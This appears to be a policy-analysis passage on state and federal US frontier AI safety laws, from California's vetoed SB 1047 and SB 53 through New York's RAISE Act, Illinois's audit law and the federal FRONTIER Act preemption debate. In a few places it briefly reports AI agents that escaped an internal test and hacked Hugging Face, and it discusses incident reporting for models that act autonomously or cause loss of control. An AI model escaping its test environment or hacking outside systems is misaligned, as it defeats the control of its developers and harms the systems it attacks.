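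The most important duty was to take reasonable care to prevent such harms. A developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing one, or used it for anything except training and testing. Developers would have judged the risk themselves, without needing the state's approval in advance, and the Attorney General could have sued those who judged badly. For a first violation that caused harm or an imminent danger, the fine could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and for later ones 30 percent. If that computing cost $500 million, the fines would have been at most $50 million and $150 million, and a court could have added damages.

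Developers would also have had to get an independent audit every year from 2026 and report any safety incident within 72 hours. Companies that rented out very large computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were and whether they planned to train a covered model.

### Amendments that came too late

The early drafts had covered more models. Air Street Press' *California's AI bill was an avoidable disaster*, by an investment firm that opposed the bill, quotes an early definition that also included any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. A given level of performance takes less computing each year, so the rule would gradually have reached models well behind the frontier. Wiener added the $100 million minimum in June to prevent this.

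The first version also included penalties for perjury and used legal terms that few people in the industry recognized. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, think this helped make the bill controversial. Wiener later adopted "reasonable care," a standard courts have long used in negligence cases. The March version would also have created a state body to oversee the development of powerful models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). By August, only a nine-member board remained, which would approve changes to the computing thresholds.

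Anthropic ended up cautiously in favor of the bill after Wiener accepted some of its suggestions, and Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, endorsed it. Google, Meta and OpenAI still opposed it. Many smaller companies and researchers had judged the bill by its first draft, and some kept attacking provisions that Wiener had changed or that had never been in it. If an advocate opens with an extreme draft, planning to bargain down, opponents may never read the final version.

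Both chambers passed the bill by wide margins in the last days of August. Astral Codex Ten gives the votes as 49 to 15 in the Assembly and 29 to 9 in the Senate, while an encyclopedia article, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, gives them as 48 to 16 and 30 to 9. Newsom waited until September 29, just before his deadline, and vetoed it.

### Four explanations for the veto

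Supporters mostly blamed lobbying. Transformer's opinion article *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* points out that Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that led the campaign against the bill, had hired a confidant of Newsom's as a lobbyist. Ron Conway, a major Democratic donor with stakes in several AI companies, reportedly lobbied against it too, and Astral Codex Ten adds that he had helped Newsom survive a 2021 recall campaign. So opponents had access to the governor, but neither account shows what they told him or that it changed his mind, and both come from the losing side. However, a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on together found Californians in favor of the bill by 62 percent to 25, which makes it more likely that Newsom was listening to somebody other than voters.

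Newsom objected to the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models, because smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. Astral Codex Ten found this hard to believe, since the bill's opponents had spent months demanding that it exempt small models. The technical point was still reasonable, and within months the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that developers could get strong performance from much less computing. But Newsom later signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations to define a frontier model. This suggests that the use of a computing threshold was not his main reason for vetoing the earlier bill.

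Other critics said that Wiener had consulted developers and academics too late. The perjury penalties and the early definition of a covered model support this criticism, because a few conversations with developers would probably have exposed both problems. So does Anthropic's move toward supporting the bill once somebody acted on its comments. But the outline had been public for five months before the bill appeared, and Wiener had been going to gatherings of AI researchers and entrepreneurs in San Francisco. Air Street Press puts much of the blame on its own side, which it says argued on social media while safety groups talked to legislators.

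The remaining explanation is that the duties were too vague. A developer could not know in advance what a court would consider an unreasonable risk, and there was little established practice to copy. The bill listed factors for a court to weigh, such as how a developer's safety plan compared with those of its competitors, but none was conclusive. Developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, were particularly worried because the duty of care covered some versions that other people had modified. The shutdown rule did not apply to copies outside the developer's control, despite claims that it would destroy open-source AI. Kohler and Klaus reply that developers already owe the public reasonable care under ordinary negligence law, so the bill mostly spelled out an existing duty. This is a good legal answer, but it would not have reassured a company whose lawyers preferred to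 leave the duty unspecified.

The later laws suggest that the duty of care and the threat of large penalties were the main reasons the bill failed. SB 53 kept the computing threshold but dropped the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. New York's governor had the same ban removed from her state's law, and Illinois never adopted one. This also fits the lobbying explanation, since a company would pay lobbyists to remove a duty that could cost it hundreds of millions of dollars. The two explanations are hard to separate, and both may be true.

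### Newsom's experts

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047, was one of the three academics who led Newsom's expert group. Astral Codex Ten joked that nothing would come of the group.

The group published a draft in March 2025, collected comments and finished in June. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) endorse no particular bill but argue that governments should not wait for a disaster before acting. They write that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great harm. They also found that the evidence of danger had grown since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on one test, and several companies had reported that their models were approaching or might have reached levels that called for stronger safeguards.

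Bommasani and colleagues mainly recommended making companies disclose more. In one index, the major developers averaged 31 percent for openness about how they reduce risks and 15 percent for openness about their models' effects on society. Bommasani and colleagues compared this with the tobacco and oil industries, whose own researchers knew about dangers long before the public did. They recommended protection for whistleblowers, a system for reporting harm, and legal protection for outsiders who test models. They used the slogan "trust but verify" to call for independent checks on what companies disclose.

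Most of these ideas had already been proposed. SB 1047 had included whistleblower protection, published safety plans and incident reports, and Wiener had added whistleblower protection to SB 53 at the end of February 2025, about three weeks before the group's draft appeared. The group gave these ideas the backing of people Newsom had picked himself. Once a leading critic of SB 1047 had signed a report in favor of mandatory disclosure, it was much harder to dismiss a disclosure bill as alarmist, and much more awkward for Newsom to veto one.

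### What advocates gave up, kept and added

The table compares SB 1047 as it reached Newsom with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the version he signed.

| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Outcome for advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties for those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Kept, with a different money test |
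| Safety plan | Write, publish and follow one | Write, publish and follow one | Kept |
| Dangerous models | Reasonable care; no release or ordinary use if the risk is unreasonable | No such rule | Gave up |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down its models | No such rule | Gave up |
| Audits | Every year from 2026 | None | Gave up |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including events that only raise the risk of disaster | Within 15 days, mostly for events that have caused harm | Kept in a weaker form |
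| Use inside the company | Covered by the ban on unreasonable risk | Covered by the safety plan and by regular confidential summaries to the state | Gave up the ban, added the summaries |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers | Employees who work on the most serious risks | Kept for fewer people |
| Largest fine | 10 percent of training computing costs, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | Mostly gave up |

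A fine of $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that can receive one, and much less for OpenAI or Google. But SB 53's fines are easier to impose. Under SB 1047, the large fines applied only to violations that caused harm or an imminent danger. Under SB 53, the Attorney General can seek a penalty from a company that fails to publish its plan or follow it. SB 53 also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so the state can punish a company that publishes a reassuring but dishonest plan.

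Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, lists coverage of internal use among her group's wins in the SB 53 negotiations. This coverage matters because developers now use their strongest models internally before releasing them, if they release them at all, and the agents that hacked Hugging Face had escaped from an internal test. But SB 1047 had already covered internal use, and more strictly. Its ban on unreasonable risk applied to any use beyond training and testing, so it would have covered a company that used an unreleased model to write its own software. SB 53 added a requirement that large developers send the state a summary of the dangers from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

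The change to incident reporting has probably done the most damage so far. Under SB 1047, a model acting autonomously without a user's request, or escaping, was a reportable incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. The Hugging Face hack would very likely have qualified, though OpenAI's lawyers might have disputed whether it increased the risk of a harm that serious. The hack fell outside SB 53's definition because it injured nobody.

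SB 53 is also harder to update. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to revise the computing thresholds every year, while SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to send recommendations to the legislature, which does not have to act on them.

### New York signs first and edits later

The RAISE Act, by Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, began much closer to SB 1047. The version that passed in June 2025 required developers to report incidents within 72 hours and banned them from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which MultiState's *New York’s AI safety bill faces uncertain fate* describes as 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Like SB 1047, it applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train.

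Governor Kathy Hochul asked for a weaker version of New York's RAISE Act after technology companies lobbied against it. *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025) reports that she agreed to sign the original bill in return for a promise that legislators would pass her changes the next year. She signed it on December 19, 2025, and the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). An advocate who stopped following the law in December would have missed three months in which its text was still changing.

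The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S.8828* (2026), replaced the original text with one that follows SB 53 closely, often word for word. It dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models and based the financial threshold on a company's revenue instead of the cost of training. The new text also has no whistleblower section. Fisher Phillips' *New York governor signs sweeping AI safety law* calls the result narrower and less punitive than the June version.

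In some respects, though, the New York law is stronger than California's. Developers still have only 72 hours to report an incident, and the maximum fine rises to $3 million for repeat violations. The law sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services and charges large developers for its costs, so its budget does not depend entirely on the legislature. A large developer may not operate a frontier model in New York without filing a statement naming its owners and a contact for the office. Developers also need the office's agreement on the timetable for their summaries of internal risks, whereas in California they set it themselves.

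The office can also write rules and consider further reporting requirements without going back to the legislature, a power that may matter more than the fines. California's emergency agency has no comparable power, so the state needs a new law to fix its definition of an incident, while New York may be able to fill some of the same gap by regulation. But a cautious superintendent could leave the power unused for years.

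### Illinois brings back the audit

Illinois passed SB 315 on May 27, 2026, by 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to Airia's *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework in Search of a* (2026). Legislators had also considered *HB4705*, which combined frontier audits with child-protection plans for chatbots, but SB 315 deals only with frontier developers. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it in early July. It takes effect in January 2027, sets the same maximum fines as New York's law, requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours and protects whistleblowers.

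From January 2028, large frontier developers must also pay for an independent audit every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that no state had required this before. California's advocates had lost their audits twice, first to the veto of SB 1047 and then to amendments that Wiener accepted in September 2025. Illinois then enacted the requirement they had traded away less than a year earlier. The audits will start two years later than they would have under SB 1047.

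The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that the Senate passed, contains sensible rules on independence. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor sees the documents without redactions, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. State officials also get the redacted report, whereas SB 1047 would have let California's Attorney General read the unredacted one.

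The auditors will check less than SB 1047's would have. DLA Piper (2026) describes their task as checking compliance with the part of the law on safety plans, whereas SB 1047's auditors would also have checked compliance with the duty of reasonable care. Each company writes its own plan, so a company that promises little could pass easily while a more ambitious one fails. Matt Schruers's complaint that nobody has defined what an AI auditor should measure also applies here. The Senate's text refers to "generally accepted auditing standards," which hardly exist for frontier AI, whereas SB 1047 would have had a state agency write standards.

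Even so, an audit is far better than nothing, because it gives someone outside the company a legal right to look at the evidence, and companies will find it harder to quietly abandon a published promise.

Law firms see the three laws as the beginning of a national standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that they share a core template, which makes compliance cheaper and probably made SB 315 easier to pass. An Illinois legislator could tell colleagues that the biggest companies were already following most of these rules in California. But copying also spreads mistakes. New York's law and the Senate's version of the Illinois bill both repeat California's clause on loss of control, including its requirement that somebody die or be injured. Advocates who want other states to copy a law should first check how it has worked, although California's SB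 53 had been in force for less than five months when Illinois voted.

### Did the failed bill help?

Revanur argues that SB 1047's failure made SB 53 possible. In her account, the fight over the first bill introduced legislators to the subject, gave Encode a working relationship with Wiener's office and pushed Newsom into appointing his experts, whose recommendations became the core of the new law. Encode co-sponsored both bills, so it has an interest in believing this.

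When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced an expert group, and legislative staff later traced SB 53's incident reporting to that group's report. He had also said that he supported the bill's aims and wanted a better approach, so vetoing Wiener's next bill, which was based on advice Newsom had asked for, would have looked like bad faith. He was in this position only because SB 1047 had reached his desk. The Center for AI Policy's licensing bill also failed, but nobody with power ever had to accept or reject it, and nobody owed its supporters an alternative.

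It is less clear that California needed SB 1047 to fail in order to get SB 53. By 2025, AI models had become more capable, the largest developers were already publishing safety plans, and the Trump administration had revoked Biden's order. Any of these could have helped a disclosure bill pass. After the veto, Dean Ball, a policy writer who had opposed SB 1047, suggested that supporters split it into separate bills on audits, whistleblowers and transparency, and predicted that "something sensible would emerge." California passed two of the three the following year. If Wiener had begun with a bill like SB 53 in 2024, it might have taken effect a year earlier, though without the veto there might have been no expert group to vouch for it.

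In New York, the evidence mostly goes against Revanur's claim. The RAISE Act started out with a ban like the one in SB 1047, but the ban was dropped and the final text came from SB 53. Illinois also borrowed from SB 53 and New York's law, apart from the audits. So SB 1047 may have helped in California despite failing, but SB 53, a modest law that had passed, was much more useful to legislators elsewhere.

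Critics of the SB 1047 campaign say it did lasting damage by hardening the opposition and giving AI safety a partisan label. The claim about hardening the opposition is plausible. Before the legislature had voted, Air Street Press was already urging opponents to fund research and meet policymakers. A year later, technology companies were organized enough to win large changes in New York, and they have also backed federal attempts to override state laws. But the companies would surely have organized against the first serious AI bill anywhere, whatever was in it.

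The charge of partisanship is weaker. SB 1047 divided Democrats. Nancy Pelosi opposed it and a Democratic governor vetoed it, while Musk, who was by then at odds with Democrats, supported it. Ball mainly feared that safety advocates would go on to ally with unions and other critics of technology, some of whom, including many of the actors who backed SB 1047, cared little about catastrophic risk, and that AI safety would become "just another generic left-wing cause."

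State votes since then give little sign of this. LegiScan labels SB 53 a partisan bill because both its legislative authors were Democrats, but the 59 Assembly members who voted for it, listed in FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), include the Republicans Diane Dixon and Kate Sanchez. In Illinois, no House Republican voted against audits, weeks before the Hugging Face hack made audits easy to support. The party's senators then published a neutral summary, Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), which did not complain about regulation. Washington may be different. Anton Leicht observed that aides there looked up which side an expert had taken on SB 1047, which suggests that some people did lose a hearing because of the fight, even if it didn't stop states from passing laws.

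### Compliance so far, and what the laws do not reach

Only California's law was in force during 2026, and outsiders can see little of how well it works. Incident reports and summaries of internal risk are exempt from public records requests, understandably, because they may describe security flaws. The state must publish anonymous totals from January 2027. New York's are due a year later, and the Senate's version of the Illinois bill set a deadline of January 2029. Until then, the public has to rely on episodes such as the watchdog group's complaint about OpenAI's coding model and the official's testimony about the Hugging Face hack. Those episodes show how easily a company can dispute a violation and how much the definitions leave out, but the public can learn little from them about whether companies are reporting what the law does cover.

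None of the three laws lets a state block the release of a model for being too dangerous. Each developer decides which abilities would be alarming and how it would respond, and the state can punish it only for breaking its own plan, hiding information or lying.

Smaller developers largely escape California's law. A company that trains a frontier model but earns less than $500 million a year has to report incidents and publish basic facts about the model, but the $1 million penalty applies only to large developers. New York's law has the same gap. A well-funded start-up could spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training before it had much revenue. SB 1047 would have covered such a company because it took the cost of training into account.

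The definition of a catastrophe is also narrow. A single incident has to threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage, and a fall in share prices does not count. A series of smaller attacks could do more harm in total without meeting the definition.

SB 53, which Newsom signed, still does not cover the models that worried him in 2024. It applies only to general-purpose models trained on broad data, and only if their training used more than 10^26 operations. A small model trained only on biological data would meet neither condition, even if it were very good at designing viruses.

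## Deciding whether to accept a trade: federal law in exchange for limits on the states

Congress could override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Technology companies want it to, because they would rather follow one set of rules than several. Safety advocates want duties that bind developers nationwide and a federal agency able to enforce them. In June 2026 two members of Congress published a draft bill that offered federal rules in exchange for limits on state laws. Advocates had to decide whether to accept it, try to improve it or help defeat it.

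### Preemption with nothing in return

The earlier attempts at preemption gave advocates an easy decision. Trump's 2025 tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, at first contained a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI regulation. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) calls the vote a clear rejection but argues that the pressure to move power from the states to Washington has continued. *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* (Leicht) points out that the moratorium threatened every group's favorite state law at once, so people who agreed on little else could all oppose it.

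House Republicans tried again in November 2025, when they considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill. Bullock (2025) noted in *AI Federalism* that the text was still unpublished four days after the attempt began. Republican senators who had fought the moratorium also opposed this version, and the House dropped it, according to Fox News' *State-level AI rules survive — for now — as Senate sinks moratorium*.

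Trump's executive order of December 11 relied on pressure instead. It created a Justice Department task force to sue states and made those with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify such laws, but five months later the work had stalled (National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*). The pressure may still have had some effect. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its AI law with a milder one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI.

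Companies kept asking for preemption because states kept introducing AI bills. The Computer & Communications Industry Association counted 1,134 introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. It also estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions. Even if the estimate is far too high, an industry that values preemption this much might give up something substantial to get it.

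### The June offer

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft. Obernolte, a California Republican, had supported the 2025 moratorium. Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had called it "morally bankrupt," according to a column in MASSterList. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), she wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to support a bill.

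The draft would have required frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety plans. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), developers would also have had to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems, and fines could have reached $1 million per violation per day, or about $30 million for a violation lasting a month. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

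According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), developers would also have to report serious incidents normally within 15 days, as in California. New York and Illinois set a 72-hour deadline, so on this point the federal bill was weaker than two of the laws it would replace.

The federal testing center would get $300 million over three years and a permanent place in law. It would leave NIST and license the auditors. State attorneys general would help enforce the new rules. Trahan said she had included the attorneys general because people feared that the Trump administration would enforce too little.

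In return, for three years, states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The draft defined development as what a developer does to a model before deploying it, including choosing its training goals, training and testing it, and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy. States could still regulate how people use AI and enforce laws that apply to everyone, such as civil rights laws. The federal transparency and audit duties would expire with the limits on the states unless Congress renewed them.

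A fact sheet from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) said the bill would "federalize" the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. It separately listed the laws the bill would "preempt," including a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. But the state laws in both groups would stop applying. The bill itself did not distinguish between the two words, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted.

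### Better than the state laws, but at what price?

People who care about AI safety disagreed sharply. Leicht wrote in *The Flood* that the safety gains "would unmistakably be real." Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher who works on catastrophic risks from AI, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought it would do more harm than good as written. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake."

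Leicht and Bullock mostly agreed about the federal half of the trade. Leicht liked the draft because it would put the most ambitious state rules into federal law, make them easier to enforce and strengthen the testing center. Bullock explained that it would also go further than the state rules. Illinois requires audits, but the developer pays the auditor and no state agency has explicit power to write detailed rules, so auditors could compete for customers by being lenient. Under the June draft, a federal agency would write rules on conflicts of interest, set minimum standards for audits and revoke bad auditors' licenses. The Commerce Department could also set a minimum quality for safety plans. Bullock says that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a plan that describes its practices only in general terms, and that California has no realistic way to demand a better one.

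The federal half had weaknesses too. Bullock could not tell what would happen to a developer that hired an auditor, opened its files and then ignored the findings. The draft protected whistleblowers only if they reported violations of federal law, so an employee who revealed a dangerous but legal project could still lose their job. Trahan's office said it might fix both problems. Another weakness is that auditors would be immune from claims over losses caused by models they had audited, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Bullock thinks the chance of being sued is the main thing that would eventually discourage companies from hiring careless auditors in Illinois. Without it, the quality of federal audits would depend heavily on an agency overseen by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who has been skeptical of AI safety concerns.

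#### What states would lose

Carson objected that the draft turned "the current floor on state AI legislation" into a federal ceiling. He said states had protected the public from technology companies for two decades while Congress did little, and he did not want to stop them when AI was changing quickly. Trahan replied that the draft made the toughest state laws national. Both descriptions are roughly fair, because Trahan was referring to state laws that existed in June, and Carson was worried about laws that states might pass later.

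How much authority the states would lose depended on the phrase "specifically regulating," which no existing preemption law uses. Bullock compared it with wording that courts have interpreted. It falls somewhere between "relating to," which would override any state law connected to AI development, and "expressly regulates," which would override only laws that name AI development. He expected courts to look at what a state law does in practice, as the Supreme Court did when California banned the sale of meat from inhumanely raised pigs. Federal law barred states from regulating slaughterhouses, and the court decided that the sales ban in effect regulated them.

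By the same reasoning, a law about chatbots could count as a law about development if companies could obey it only by changing how they train their models. Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly override parts of a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and might override Idaho's law on chatbots and children. He was more concerned about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, as AI became more dangerous and the danger harder to deny.

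Bullock would accept a narrower exchange, in which federal rules on audits, transparency and incident reports replaced state rules on the same subjects. He also thought that critics who rejected the whole approach underestimated the harm of doing nothing. On June 12 the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Officials had improvised with powers meant for other purposes, and the company got no hearing. He expected more decisions like this if no law was passed.

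#### Whose position would improve with time?

Leicht had argued for a trade before the draft existed. He expected safety advocates to gain ground against the AI industry as the public became more worried about AI, but he thought both would lose influence to much larger groups concerned with jobs and children. Those groups had willingly helped defeat the moratorium, but they would have little reason to protect a clause about catastrophic risk if dropping it would get their own bill passed. Leicht therefore wanted a deal before the 2026 midterm elections. He said advocates should keep their own demands narrow but demand more than a federal copy of SB 53, perhaps light testing before release.

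He also advised both sides to negotiate quietly at first, because an advocate known to be discussing preemption would lose allies even if the talks failed. The 2026 negotiations soon became public. Two weeks before Trahan released any text, a coalition urged her in a letter to reject "any deal that would preempt state AI laws" (Tech Oversight Project, 2026).

In Leicht's account, the groups opposing preemption were betting that the federal offer would keep improving because of new state laws and growing public interest. They had also joined a broad alliance whose other members would never trade preemption for rules on catastrophic risk. Leicht disagreed with the strategy but called both choices reasonable.

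### The advertisements against Trahan

Americans for Responsible Innovation began advertising against Trahan in her district on June 1, three days before the draft came out. The MASSterList column describes the two spots from the six-figure campaign. One showed footage of 1960s civil rights protests, then claimed that "AI oligarchs" wanted to undo civil rights and that Trahan was on their side. The other played "Amazing Grace" over headlines linking chatbots to a suicide and a school shooting, then asked viewers to call her.

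The ads greatly exaggerated what the draft would do. The draft preserved general civil rights laws and let states regulate chatbots once companies had deployed them. The second ad had slightly more basis, since Bullock thought some child safety laws might be at risk. Carson's own article in *The Boston Globe* was much more accurate than his group's ads. It said that the draft did not ban every state AI law and that its sponsors were right about the exemptions.

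Leicht objected mainly to the campaign's effect on other politicians. He argued that a legislator who cares about AI safety, and is willing to make unpopular compromises to get it, may see what happened to Trahan and stay out of the issue. He also wondered how many potential cosponsors the campaign had scared away. The MASSterList columnist made a similar point, adding that Trahan faced only token opposition for re-election, so the ads could do little except alienate an ally or warn others against working with Republicans.

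Speaking for the group when the campaign began, Carson said the ads were meant to mobilize constituents and that Trahan had many ways to pass federal safeguards without sweeping away state protections (quoted in MacKenzie, *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption*). He answered the charge that the campaign had no purpose, but not the worry about future partners. A defender could add that legislators should expect pressure when they propose something their own supporters strongly oppose.

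The public record gives Leicht's claim little support so far. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors for the July bill, the same six members who released the June draft. So the ads did not drive any of them away, although nobody new had joined them by then either. The record would not show whether other legislators had privately decided against helping. Representative Celeste Maloy's later work with Democrats on the SAFE AI Act does not settle the question, because that bill leaves stronger state laws in place and would not have provoked the same campaign.

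### How the offer changed

Most of the June draft went into the 11 bills that cleared the House science committee in July. The safety rules and the limits on states went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23. The table compares the act with the draft, using the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July |
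|---|---|---|
| Audits | Every six months for developers with over $500 million in revenue | Every year for large developers; continuous assessment by a licensed body for the very largest |
| Power to stop a model | No clear power | Commerce Secretary can suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| State rules affected | All rules specifically about developing AI models | New duties on developers concerning transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk |
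| Laws protecting children | Some possibly at risk | Exempt |
| End of preemption | After three years | No end date |

The FRONTIER Act was close to the exchange Bullock had said he could accept. It also improved on the state laws in two ways. First, its summary lists loss of control over a model as a reportable incident without mentioning injury, so the Hugging Face hack would probably have qualified. Second, emergency orders would expire after 45 or 90 days, depending on their type, and developers could challenge them at a hearing and in court. Anthropic had no such protections when the government restricted Fable 5.

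In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed some of the changes but raised new objections. The limits on states would begin at once, while the market for licensed auditors would take years to develop. The limits would also be permanent, and the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. The group also worried that developers would decide for themselves whether a risky model's benefits justified releasing it.

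On November 19, after the election, Trahan published an outline of a new version with "floor preemption," which would override state laws that protect people less than the federal law does and leave stronger ones in place. This could be hard to apply. If a state required faster incident reports than Congress but imposed smaller fines, somebody would have to decide whether its law was stronger. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, write that the new version would also widen incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

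Trahan had not released the full text by November 29. Saxena reported that Obernolte had hoped in September for a committee hearing in November and a House vote in December, but the FRONTIER Act will expire in early January unless Congress passes it. Experts were still arguing over the basic question on December 1 at the panel Keith covered, where Utah state representative Doug Fiefia complained that "three years is a lifetime in AI." His complaint fits the June draft better than the FRONTIER Act, whose limits on states had no end date.

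A floor also gives companies much less of what they wanted. They would still have to follow every state law that went further than the federal one, so Trahan is now asking them to accept new federal duties for very little in return.

### When to accept and when to wait

A simple calculation can show what the two sides disagree about. All the numbers are invented. Suppose that existing state law is worth 4, the federal deal 6 and a better future federal law 10. Let *p* be the chance of getting the better law if advocates refuse the deal. If they refuse and fail, they still have the state laws. Waiting is therefore worth

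10*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 + 6*p*.

Accepting is better if 4 + 6*p* is less than 6, which is true when *p* is below one third. An advocate should therefore take the deal if they think the better law has a 20 percent chance, and refuse if they think it has a 50 percent chance.

That threshold moves a long way when the assumptions change. To allow for time, suppose that each score measures the benefit over six years.

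| Assumption | Value of waiting | Value of accepting | Accept if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4 + 6*p* | 6 | 1/3 |
| The better law takes three years to arrive | 4 + 3*p* | 6 | 2/3 |
| States would improve their laws from 4 to 5 | 5 + 5*p* | 6 | 1/5 |
| The deal also cancels other state laws worth 1 | 4 + 6*p* | 5 | 1/6 |
| Federal lawsuits weaken state law from 4 to 3 | 3 + 7*p* | 6 | 3/7 |

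Delay makes accepting the trade more attractive because the better law would have less time to do good. Three years is a realistic delay, since a law that Trump would veto could not be enacted before January 2029 unless Congress overrode him. But if the states are making progress, waiting becomes more attractive, because a deal that freezes state law also prevents whatever they would have done next. If the better law takes three years and the states improve in the meantime, the threshold is 2/5, close to its original value.

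In effect, Leicht argues that *p* is low and that delay is harmful. Carson expects more progress from the states. Bullock thinks the June draft would have canceled too many other laws, so narrower wording could change his answer even if his view of the future stayed the same.

Expiry dates matter even more. Suppose that the deal and its limits on states both end after three years, and the old state laws then come back into force. Suppose also that the better law could not have arrived before then. Accepting gives three years of the deal, worth 3, followed by three years with the same chance of the better law as before, worth 2 + 3*p*, for a total of 5 + 3*p*. Waiting is worth 4 + 3*p*, so accepting is better whatever *p* is. The June draft had roughly this structure. The main danger would be the deal making the better law less likely, for example because legislators thought they had finished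 with AI. Accepting would still be better here unless it reduced that chance by more than 33 percentage points.

The FRONTIER Act's permanent preemption removes this advantage, and its starting date could be worse still. If state rules lost their force at once and the federal ones took two years to begin, advocates would benefit for only four of the six years. The deal would then be worth 4, the same as existing state law, so accepting could never be better than refusing. This example exaggerates the problem, because the bill sets 180-day deadlines for its main regulations and only the audits would probably take years. But an advocate could reasonably ask that each state rule stay in force until its federal replacement is working.

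The calculation so far assumes that advocates can make the deal law by accepting it, which they could not have done in June. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers did not expect the draft to get out of committee or pass the House, and Leicht thought it would probably never pass. Suppose that advocates' support would have raised its chance of passing by 10 percentage points. If *p* is 0.2, waiting is worth 5.2 and the deal is better by 0.8, but supporting it gains only a tenth of that, or 0.08. An advocate who would lose allies worth more than 0.08 should withhold support, despite preferring the deal. The potential loss of allies might justify staying silent or requesting amendments, but it doesn't justify running advertisements against the sponsor.

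### What the election does and does not show

Leicht had warned against gambling on the midterms, but the groups that rejected the June draft did better from the election than he feared. Democrats won both chambers, and within weeks Trahan was offering to let stronger state laws survive. Leicht had also expected catastrophic risk to get lost among more popular concerns after the election. So far it has not, since Trahan's new version adds rules on AI systems that help build other AI systems, a subject that mainly interests people worried about losing control of AI.

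The election only partly explains the better offer. The sponsors had already narrowed the limits on states in July, more than three months before the election, after criticism from several directions. The summer's accidents also strengthened the case for regulation.

*p* is the chance that a better law passes, and even a better offer would still have to get past a filibuster and Trump's veto to become law. Leicht's prediction that a partisan bill would fail in the Senate remains untested. If nothing passes before 2029, advocates will have waited three years for an outline, although the states may have used the time well.

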